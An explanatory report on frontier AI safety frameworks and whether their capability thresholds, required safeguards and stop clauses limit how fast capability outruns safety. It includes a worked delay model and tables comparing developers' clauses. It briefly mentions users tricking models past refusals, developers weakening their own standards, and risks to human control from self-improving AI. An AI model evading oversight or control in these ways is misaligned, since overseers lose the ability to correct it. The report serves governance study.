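# Do if-then safety commitments already limit how fast AI capability may outrun safety?

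## What are if-then commitments, and what does relative speed mean?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and responding when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer deploys the model or develops it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include regulations of the same form.

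Relative speed is how fast AI capability advances compared with how fast people get better at securing, aligning and overseeing it (aligning a model means getting it to act as its developers intend). If a developer doubled the pace of both its capability progress and its safety progress, relative speed would stay the same. An if-then commitment doesn't set this ratio explicitly, but the way its parts fit together may still limit it.

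### The parts of an if-then commitment

The usual example of an if-then commitment concerns biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, explains the example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. The "if" of the commitment, its capability threshold, is therefore a model whose coaching would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10 per cent for a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

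The "then" names two required safeguards, one for each way the danger could arise. First, a user could trick the model into helping, with prompts that get around its training to refuse. The developer may therefore deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. Second, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and train the refusals away. The developer may therefore keep the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

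A stop clause applies when these safeguards are not ready. In Karnofsky's version, the developer then does not deploy or even store such a model, which in practice means pausing development once tests indicate that the threshold is close. Without a stop clause, the developer would only be stating good intentions, and capability could pass the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

If-then commitments depend on the tests. A conclusive test would have novices build and release a real weapon, so nobody can run it. Developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and try to have them trigger before a model reaches the level of real concern. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods). It aimed to have the tests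 trigger a factor of six below the level of real concern. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

The example is no longer hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

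### Where the idea came from

Two documents from September 2023 started the practice. Anthropic published its policy on the 19th. A week later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Although METR published second, Anthropic credited it with originating the approach.

Under METR's definition of these policies, a developer states what level of capability it "is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures, and when going further would be too dangerous until those measures improve. The aim was "to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have". METR revised the page a month later, after readers worried that it seemed to offer voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, but it kept the definition. Taken literally, the definition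 requires protection to be ahead of capability at every moment, however fast either one is moving.

Anthropic came closer to addressing relative speed. In the post that launched its policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The policy itself explicitly commits Anthropic to the pause, in almost the same words. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

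The closest wording is in the document's rules for testing, where Anthropic considers what it would do "if model scaling outpaces our safety progress". It says it may train models to slightly below the level of real concern, and would then pause until the corresponding safety measures were ready. This compares two rates of progress and requires capability work to wait when safety is slower. Anthropic therefore had relative speed in mind, at least in passing, when it wrote the first framework.

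They also expected the rule to speed up safety work. A company that cannot scale until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it, and Anthropic presents this as a main attraction of the design in its launch post. Karnofsky makes the same point about planning, since a developer that expects to reach a threshold in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff and research it needs by then. He quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. (Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses; interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model.) If commitments do have this effect, they can improve relative speed even if no developer ever pauses.

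*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on large AI companies to lay out "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete. Karnofsky adopted the term as the general label and credits it to an earlier paper.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined them later. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Eight of the twenty signatories had still published nothing by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In December 2025, METR's *Common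 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a framework.

Of those twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies' frameworks have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A developer that promises only to hold back deployment can keep training more capable models for its own use, so seven is the better count of companies whose frameworks could, even in principle, have slowed capability itself at the end of 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. METR's excerpt from the law shows that the developer still defines the thresholds.

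### Capability, speed and relative speed

The "if" in a commitment is usually an absolute-capability trigger, meaning that it describes something a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a clear example. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the threshold when it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as better tools become common.

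Some absolute thresholds are less fixed. In 2023 Anthropic said in a footnote that a model needing stronger safeguards might later need weaker ones if biological or cyber defences advanced. It refused to weaken safeguards just because another company had a dangerous model. The footnote is a small step towards a relative measure, because it lets progress in protection change what counts as dangerous.

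An absolute-speed trigger describes a rate of progress. The leading example is a research-acceleration threshold, which concerns how far AI automates or speeds up AI research itself. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. Researchers who produce twice as much may not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power or for long experiments to finish. Anthropic was close to this threshold by November 2026, when, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help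 from AI.

Anthropic's doubling threshold is a ratio, but it isn't a relative-speed rule because it compares AI with its own past. It would trigger at the same point whether safety research had stood still or tripled its pace.

A relative-speed trigger would compare capability with safety directly. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes the purest version, in which the two should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, development would follow the 45-degree line. The area below the line, where capability is ahead of safety, contains the dangers that the paper says developers should never reach. Applying this as a rule requires a unit for safety, a unit for capability, and some reason to think that one step of the first is worth one step of the second, because the same history gives a different slope in different units.

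A more recent proposal shows how a worry about relative speed can become an if-then commitment when someone tries to make it usable. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI might accelerate its own development as soon as 2027 and outrun improvements in monitoring and safety. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he proposed common limits that developers would not cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* adds that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Even without those details, the proposal is an if-then commitment because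 it pairs a capability level with a safety condition.

### The thesis, and the doubt about it

A separate rule about relative speed may be redundant. The thesis is that thresholds for absolute capability and absolute speed already limit relative speed, once a developer pairs them with required safeguards and a stop clause. If safety research is slow, the developer reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready and has to wait, whereas fast research makes waiting unnecessary. Either way, capability passes the threshold no sooner than the safeguards allow, and over a series of thresholds its average pace cannot exceed theirs for long. Nobody has to measure either speed or agree on common units. The argument assumes that the tests give warning in time and that the developer obeys the stop clause.

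Research-acceleration thresholds put the most strain on the thesis. When AI speeds up AI research, the warning time (from the first sign of a threshold to its crossing) may shrink, but the lead time people need to build and test safeguards may not. METR wrote in 2023 that protecting against AI able to automate AI research might require major advances in basic science, over a long and unpredictable period, and that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause. According to the thesis, such a pause would mean the rule was working as intended.

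It is unclear what condition must be met before capability can advance. Under METR's definition, a developer must be able to handle the capability safely. Under Anthropic's launch post, the company must be able to "comply with the necessary safety procedures". These conditions are equivalent only while the listed procedures are a good guide to safety readiness, the actual ability to keep a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic recognised this gap from the start. It wrote that meeting its higher standards was "not just a procedural matter", and it required not only that expert red-teamers try to get catastrophic help from a model, but that they fail.

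A developer with a good test can still change the list of safeguards it requires. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard. The standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, and it now exempted all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have had good reasons for it, but such a change makes the standard easier to meet without making the model harder to steal. Even if the list stays the same, developers need a way to tell whether the safeguards are sufficient, which Karnofsky counts among the "huge open questions" of the whole approach. So a developer could meet every condition in its framework, and wait whenever the framework required it to, while capability drew further ahead of anyone's ability to control it.

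## Is a threshold paired with a safeguard already a rule about relative speed?

A threshold paired with a safeguard is a rule about relative speed to the extent that the length of the wait at the threshold depends on how fast capability and safety are each advancing.

A small mathematical model makes this claim precise and helps show where it fails. The model is this report's own illustration, not part of any developer's framework. Its doubling times come from published estimates, and its other numbers are assumptions.

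### How the delay depends on both speeds

Imagine a series of capability thresholds, numbered from 1 upwards, with a matching series of safeguard levels. Capability may pass threshold k only if safeguards have reached level k. If C is the highest threshold that capability has passed and S is the highest level of safeguards in place, the rule is that at every moment

C ≤ S.

Now suppose the developer sees the first sign of a coming threshold and starts building the safeguards that day. Capability would reach the threshold after the warning time, W, and the safeguards will be ready after the lead time, L. The developer therefore has to hold capability back for

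delay = L − W, if L is longer than W, and zero otherwise.

W depends on the speed of AI progress. If the warning comes n doublings of capability before the threshold, and each doubling takes d months, then W = n × d. Faster progress means a smaller d, so the same warning sign gives the developer less time.

Suppose a warning comes two doublings of capability before the threshold, and the safeguards take nine months to build. If capability doubles every seven months, the developer has 14 months' warning and finishes with five months to spare. If it doubles every four months, the developer has eight months' warning and must wait one month for the safeguards. If it doubles every 89 days, the warning is just under six months and the wait is about three. But if the developer can build the same safeguards in half the time, it doesn't have to wait in any of these cases.

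| Capability doubles every | Warning time | Delay if safeguards take 9 months | Delay if safeguards take 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | none | none |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month | none |
| 89 days | just under 6 months | about 3 months | none |

The threshold and the warning sign are in the same place in all six cases, and only the two speeds differ. The developer has to wait whenever L/d, the number of times capability would double while the developer builds the safeguards, is greater than n. L/d is therefore a simple measure of relative speed. If both kinds of work became twice as fast, so that capability doubled every two months instead of four and the safeguards took four and a half months instead of nine, L/d would still be 2.25. The developer would still have to wait, but for half a month instead of a month.

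Over a series of thresholds, the rule also limits the average pace of capability growth. Suppose the thresholds are two doublings apart and a single team builds each set of safeguards in turn, taking nine months per set. Without the rule, capability with an 89-day doubling time would cross a threshold about every six months. Under the rule, it can cross one only every nine months, so its average doubling time rises to four and a half months. A developer whose capability would otherwise double every four months would end up with the same average, because the safety team's pace limits both.

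All three doubling times refer to METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The four-month figure is close to an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

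These estimates are open to dispute. METR's figure rises from 89 to 131 days if the series starts in 2023 instead of 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its values for recent models, cutting them by up to 20 per cent. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as close to any particular danger. The examples therefore show how the delay depends on speed, but they don't predict how long any real developer would have to wait.

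### Between thresholds and above the last one

The rule limits levels, so the gap between capability and safety can widen freely between thresholds. Suppose two neighbouring thresholds are six doublings apart, with a warning two doublings before the higher one. For the four doublings before the warning, the developer need not do any safety work. If capability doubled every 89 days, it would grow sixteenfold in just under a year while the safeguards stayed the same.

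A defender of the thesis can reply that widening this gap adds no danger until capability reaches the next threshold, because thresholds are supposed to mark the points where existing safeguards stop being enough. This is a good reply if developers have put the thresholds in the right places. But some risks may grow gradually, and a developer may misjudge where a threshold belongs.

One remedy is to add intermediate thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch significant risks that may appear before a model reaches the main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. The new levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment.

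Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, goes further, proposing that developers break each dangerous capability down into the simpler skills a model must have first, and commit to safeguards when those skills appear. In the illustration, this would shorten the stretches without a threshold and give an earlier warning.

Pistillo also raises objections to his own proposal. Researchers may not understand capabilities well enough to list their components, and new capabilities may appear too fast for any list to stay current. He wants standards bodies to agree on the list, but the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. He answers that companies could start with whatever they already agree on, through an industry group such as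 the Frontier Model Forum. That would be faster, but it would leave out the capabilities on which experts disagree, which may include some of the newest.

The rule also has no effect above the last threshold anyone has defined, which is a more basic problem. Pistillo reports the criticism that Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, did name a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. It required at least the "ASL-4" security standard, meant to stop theft by states. But Anthropic had not yet written a full ASL-4 standard, and for its higher weapons threshold it promised details in a future update.

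Anthropic's solution was to extend the series whenever it moved a model up to stronger safeguards, by adding to its policy any further thresholds for which those safeguards would be too weak. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. In principle, the developer would then always have another threshold ahead of it. The deadline ensures that each threshold has safeguards described for it, but a description that arrives just before a model reaches the threshold leaves almost no time to build them.

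Google DeepMind leaves some of these choices until even later. Its 2026 framework says the company may determine the specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate for models beyond the current frontier. This is reasonable, since an early plan might defend against the wrong threat, but it means part of the lead time may begin only after the warning time has run out. The company does say it will apply safeguards earlier where appropriate.

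Revising a framework also takes time. According to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company published its four versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, roughly seven to nine months apart. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow between three and four and a half times from one version to the next. If new thresholds arrive only with new versions, the pace of safety depends partly on how often the framework is revised.

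The illustration also treats the safeguards on the developer's list as equivalent to safety readiness. If they are not, the halved lead time in the table may be less reassuring, because a developer can cut it from nine months to four and a half either by building safeguards faster or by requiring fewer of them. Both remove the delay, but requiring fewer safeguards does not make the model safer.

### When the developer notices too late

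So far we have assumed that the developer notices the warning sign as soon as it appears. In practice it has to run tests, and capability keeps growing between them. Six months is a realistic interval between tests. METR quotes Microsoft's framework as requiring an initial assessment of its models at least every six months, and the European Union's code of practice requires updated reports on a company's most capable models at least as often.

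In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning sign at one check, and the developer loses six months of warning before the next check.

| Capability doubles every | Growth between six-monthly checks | Warning left in the worst case | Delay if safeguards take 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 8 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2 months | 7 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | none | 9 months, starting after the threshold |

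At the slowest rate, late notice causes a one-month wait that the developer would otherwise have avoided. At the fastest, capability grows by slightly more than two doublings, or a factor of four, between checks, so it passes the threshold a few days before the developer sees any warning. The developer has then broken the rule without knowing it, and obeying the stop clause can only limit the damage. Halving the lead time also no longer removes every delay. With a four-month doubling time, the developer would still have to wait two and a half months.

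The tests also take time. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company should ideally finish its full assessment and decide what to do within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. With an 89-day doubling time, a month allows roughly another 25% growth.

### False alarms and misses

A rule based only on the speed of AI progress, which required a halt whenever progress was fast, would go wrong in two of the four possible situations.

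| | Safety keeps up | Safety lags |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast AI progress** | A speed limit would halt work for no good reason. The pairing lets work continue. | A speed limit would halt work. The pairing also makes capability wait once it reaches a threshold. |
| **Slow AI progress** | Neither rule halts work, and neither needs to. | Neither rule halts work while capability stays below the threshold, although safety is falling behind. |

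The pairing corrects the false alarm in the top left, because fast progress alone is no reason to stop if safeguards are ready when capability arrives. This is the best argument for preferring the pairing to a plain speed limit, and it matters most if AI comes to speed up safety research as much as everything else.

It doesn't correct the miss in the bottom right, where a developer that neglects safety while its models stay below the threshold breaks no rule, however far its safety work falls behind.

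If the developer always obeys its stop clause, the neglect may force it to pause later. Suppose years of underinvestment mean that the safeguards will take 18 months instead of nine. Even with a seven-month doubling time and 14 months' warning, the developer then has to wait four months. On this view, the miss only postpones the delay. A developer that expects the delay can avoid it by hiring safety staff early, as supporters of if-then commitments hope.

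But some of the harm may come before any threshold is reached. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments may be a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents. No single incident is large enough to serve as the "if", so such risks could grow for a long time while the rule had no effect. The incentive to prepare is also weak if managers think the threshold is far off, or suspect that the company will change its policy once it is reached. A rule that set a ratio between capability and safety might cover harm that comes before a threshold, but it would require measuring both in common units, which pairing a threshold with a safeguard does not.

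### How developers have tried to get earlier warning

Most published safety frameworks deal with late warning by setting how often to test. Some set the interval by gains in capability. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major breakthrough in methods. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run.

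Scheduling tests by capability growth has the clear advantage that when progress speeds up, the next test comes sooner, so the growth between tests stays about the same. A schedule set in months allows more growth between tests as progress gets faster. Naver, a South Korean company, combines the two. Its goal, as quoted by METR, is to test every three months, or earlier if performance has increased sixfold.

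Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar combination. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model, such as better prompts and software tools. Anthropic said it counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. That was a sensible stopgap in 2025, but if AI speeds up this kind of work, each six-month period will contain more of it, and the calendar limit will become less protective.

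The tests also need a safety buffer so that they give a warning before a model reaches the real threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer and a fourfold test interval, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the real threshold. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic explained that the buffer would let training continue safely during the tests.

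Google DeepMind's buffer works similarly. In its 2024 framework, the company promised early-warning tests with a "pass" condition that would flag when a model might reach a threshold before its next test. The company calls this condition the alert threshold in its later frameworks.

Both buffers are meant to prevent a developer from passing a threshold between tests. Neither company based the size of its buffer on how long the safeguards would take, so a buffer can work as intended and still give too little time. If it gives three months' notice and the safeguards take nine, the developer still has to wait six months. In the terms of the illustration, these buffers help ensure that the developer can follow the rule C ≤ S, but following it may still require a long wait.

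The provision closest to a relative-speed rule appears in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025. Under it, the company might test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' frameworks against a common set of criteria, treats the provision as a partial step towards tracking risks in the outside world and adds that it could be more specific. The 2026 version of the framework keeps the provision.

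The illustration suggests what a more specific version might look like. To get nine months' warning, the developer would need to set the alert 1.3 doublings before the threshold if capability doubles every seven months, 2.25 doublings before it at four months, and 3.1 at 89 days. In other words, the alert would have to come when capability was about 2.4, 4.8 or 8.4 times below the threshold. To allow for six-monthly checks as well, those factors would have to rise to about 4.4, 13 and 35. (These are multiples of task length, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which was in effective compute.)

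A buffer of 35 would produce many false alarms, which may be one reason developers prefer to leave the adjustment to judgement. Google DeepMind's wording is flexible, since the company "may" adjust the alert but does not have to. The wording also allows an adjustment after a model has set off the alert, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold. That is fair if the alert was too sensitive, but the same company designs the alert, monitors it and decides whether to adjust it.

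Other provisions come closer to protecting the lead time. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a checkpoint that came before testing for its full AI research thresholds. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, the security standard for the lower of its two research thresholds. This ties a warning sign to a stage of preparation, as the illustration suggests a framework should, but the policy did not make that preparation a condition for continuing.

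Under the same policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. This brings the safeguards forward, possibly long before they are needed, and makes a late warning less likely. For a model only just below a threshold, the policy also let the official in charge restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. Both provisions can cause safety work to start earlier when a test is poor.

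Magic made the same kind of commitment about tests. METR quotes Magic's promise to halt further development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. This accounts for the time needed to build the tests, which is easy to overlook but matters because a developer can't use them to detect dangerous capabilities until they exist.

The European code looks further ahead than most company policies. In METR's excerpt, signatories must act when a model's risks are unacceptable and also when they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become so. Read strictly, this would rule out waiting for the threshold before starting on the safeguards. But the excerpt doesn't define "soon", and a developer whose safeguards take a year to build has to look much further ahead than one whose safeguards take a week.

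Acting on foreseeable risks requires forecasts. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it intended to forecast when its models would reach each threshold, to help it prepare. Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for forecasts, but only informal ones that looked no further than the next round of testing. A forecast that short can help with the timing of tests, but a security team can't use it to decide whether to start a nine-month project now.

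### Why security is hard to schedule

In February 2025, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained some of the practical difficulties with if-then commitments, after first crediting them with letting people sidestep arguments about how quickly AI will advance. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far away can accept a commitment that will impose no burden if they are right.

The illustration supports only part of this. A developer that notices thresholds in time and always obeys the rule doesn't need a forecast to be safe, because a bad forecast would only delay it. But it does need a forecast to avoid that delay, because it has to decide when to start work on the safeguards. The argument about speed therefore becomes an argument about when to spend money on security.

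Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, hopes that the commitments will change how managers think about that spending. Without them, he argues, a company's leaders can easily see model development as the core of the business and security as a nice extra. A commitment makes them see that security could one day become the "rate-limiting step" on building better models. He says he has seen companies put more staff and resources into security as a result. This is useful evidence that the pairing can shorten lead times, though Painter helped companies write their policies and gave no figures.

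Nobody knows how long the strongest safeguards would take. Painter thought developers of models that could automate AI research might need security strong enough to resist a state, or arguments about alignment and control that might not yet be technically possible. Experts disagree about whether any company could keep a determined state out, or for how long. In the illustration, L is then unknown and may have no upper limit. The formula still requires capability to wait, but a company can't use it to plan a date.

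Staffing is another difficulty, especially for start-ups. Painter mentioned companies that had reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting all other work and moving the company's whole team onto security.

This breaks the illustration's assumption that capability keeps growing at its usual rate while the safeguards are being built. In a company that small, the same people do both kinds of work, so capability growth slows as soon as safety work begins. That makes the rule safer than it looks in the table, but also much more burdensome, which gives a small company a strong reason to put off the safety work. A large company can do both at once, so the delay comes later, at the threshold.

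The warning time is also least reliable for AI research. Painter said that once AI systems can automate research, it becomes hard to bound how fast progress will be. The illustration assumed that each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose a developer expects two doublings of four months each but discovers partway through that AI help is cutting the second to two months. The warning time falls from eight months to six, and the delay rises from one month to three, even though the threshold and safeguards have not changed.

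Better tests might help, but Painter thought they were becoming harder to make. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take human experts about eight hours. Models already did roughly as well as people did in their first two hours, and he expected they might soon master the full eight-hour tasks. Once a model can do every task in a test, the test no longer shows how far the model is from the threshold.

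He suggested that developers might instead look at how much they use AI in their own research, or at incident reports. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework similarly allows the company to use information about how far it has accelerated its own AI research, alongside its tests. Such information is closer to what the threshold describes, but it may arrive later because a company can measure an acceleration only once it has begun.

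Painter worried most about what happens when the capabilities arrive before the safeguards are ready. He thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to break through their own thresholds because a competitor was doing so. The calculated delay, which is the number of months by which the safeguards miss the warning time, would then be an estimate of how long a company must resist that pressure. The stop clause may be harder to obey for three months than for one.

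He concluded that faster progress on security would make all of this easier, and he asked security researchers to find ways for small AI companies to adopt advanced protection cheaply. In the illustration, that means reducing L, which removes the delay without requiring anyone to slow down. This works only if the cheaper protection is as good as what it replaces.

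## What must be in place when an AI research threshold is reached?

Companies promise different things for when AI starts to automate AI research. OpenAI promises to halt development at its higher threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind and Amazon mainly promise to hold back deployment. Anthropic used to require strong security and a written argument about misalignment, but since February 2026 it has relied mostly on safety goals and published reports.

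How strict the rule C ≤ S is depends on which safeguards count towards S and which activity a company must delay until they are in place. The choice of activity matters especially for AI research. When a model could help someone build a weapon, much of the danger comes from outsiders, so a company can reduce it by not releasing the model. But a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, where a ban on public release has no effect.

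### The clauses compared

The table below covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and its replacement, version 3, and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft. In its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework, but it had apparently not published a new version by the end of November. Google DeepMind published a new version in April 2026, but its rows show the 2025 clauses.

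| Company and threshold | Trigger | Safeguards named | What must wait for them | Who decides that they suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls at the High standard | Development waits for security, and deployment for any other safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace | Safeguards and security at a Critical standard, which OpenAI has yet to define | Further development | The chief executive or a delegate |
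| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-4 | A model can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment | Training and deployment wait for security; the affirmative case has no separate deadline | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-5 | Two years of progress in one year | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case | Training and deployment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
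| Anthropic, version 3 | AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities advance | Safety goals and risk reports, some with external review | No automatic halt | Anthropic, with some powers for its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress much faster than its historical rate | Security at about RAND level 3, and a safety case | External deployment and large-scale internal deployment | An internal governance body |
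| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security at about RAND level 4, and a safety case | External deployment and large-scale internal deployment | An internal governance body |
| Amazon | A model can fully automate the development of frontier models | "Appropriate safeguards" | Deployment | Amazon |
| Microsoft | A model can do expert-level work on its own, including AI research | Measures chosen to fit the risk | Deployment, and also development if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Executive officers or their delegates |

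RAND, a research institute, grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Level 3 should stop criminal groups, and level 4 should stop most operations by capable states. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

Some triggers describe work that a model can do, such as the work of an entry-level researcher (Anthropic) or the full automation of AI research (Amazon). A company can test for these abilities before the model has had any effect. Other triggers describe how fast progress has become. A company can observe this only after progress has sped up, so to act earlier it must rely on a forecast.

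Security is the most common safeguard. It is meant to stop thieves from copying such a model, which they could use to speed up their own AI research. But security doesn't address OpenAI's stated reason for the Critical threshold, which is that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI, could appear too quickly for its oversight practices to catch. Of the safeguards in the table, Anthropic's affirmative case is aimed most directly at this danger.

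In every row, the company judges its own safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review a decision, but only the board itself can reverse it. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before going ahead, but did not need either body's approval.

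### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI measures its High threshold for self-improvement against what its researchers could do in 2024. Its framework's table of safeguards lists only security for this threshold. For cybersecurity at the same level, OpenAI also requires protection against misuse before external deployment and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The shorter list for self-improvement is odd, because a self-improving model does its work in large-scale internal use. Another part of the framework narrows the gap by calling for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High in any category.

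OpenAI describes the High threshold mainly as a time to prepare. The Critical threshold will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and OpenAI writes that it must have made "significant progress" on them by the time it reaches High. This is one of the few clauses in any framework that ties a warning sign to the time needed to prepare the next set of safeguards. But OpenAI does not define significant progress or promise to stop if it has made too little.

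A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. Meeting either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is AI producing a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

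At this threshold, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Unlike the rules for High, this requirement applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This makes it one of the strongest stop clauses for AI research in any framework, though its strength depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards and controls.

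### Why "specified" is weaker than "working"

Specifying a safeguard means deciding what it must do, while a working safeguard must also be built and pass its tests. Suppose a model reaches the Critical threshold in January. By the end of February, the company has written a standard that requires isolated computers, constant monitoring of the model and protection against theft by states. Its engineers finish building and testing all this in October. A halt that lasts until the safeguards are specified would end in February, eight months before one that lasts until they work. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow fourfold in that time.

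The literal wording replaces the lead time, L, in the earlier formula with the time needed to write the safeguards down. The halt could then be short even if safety were far behind.

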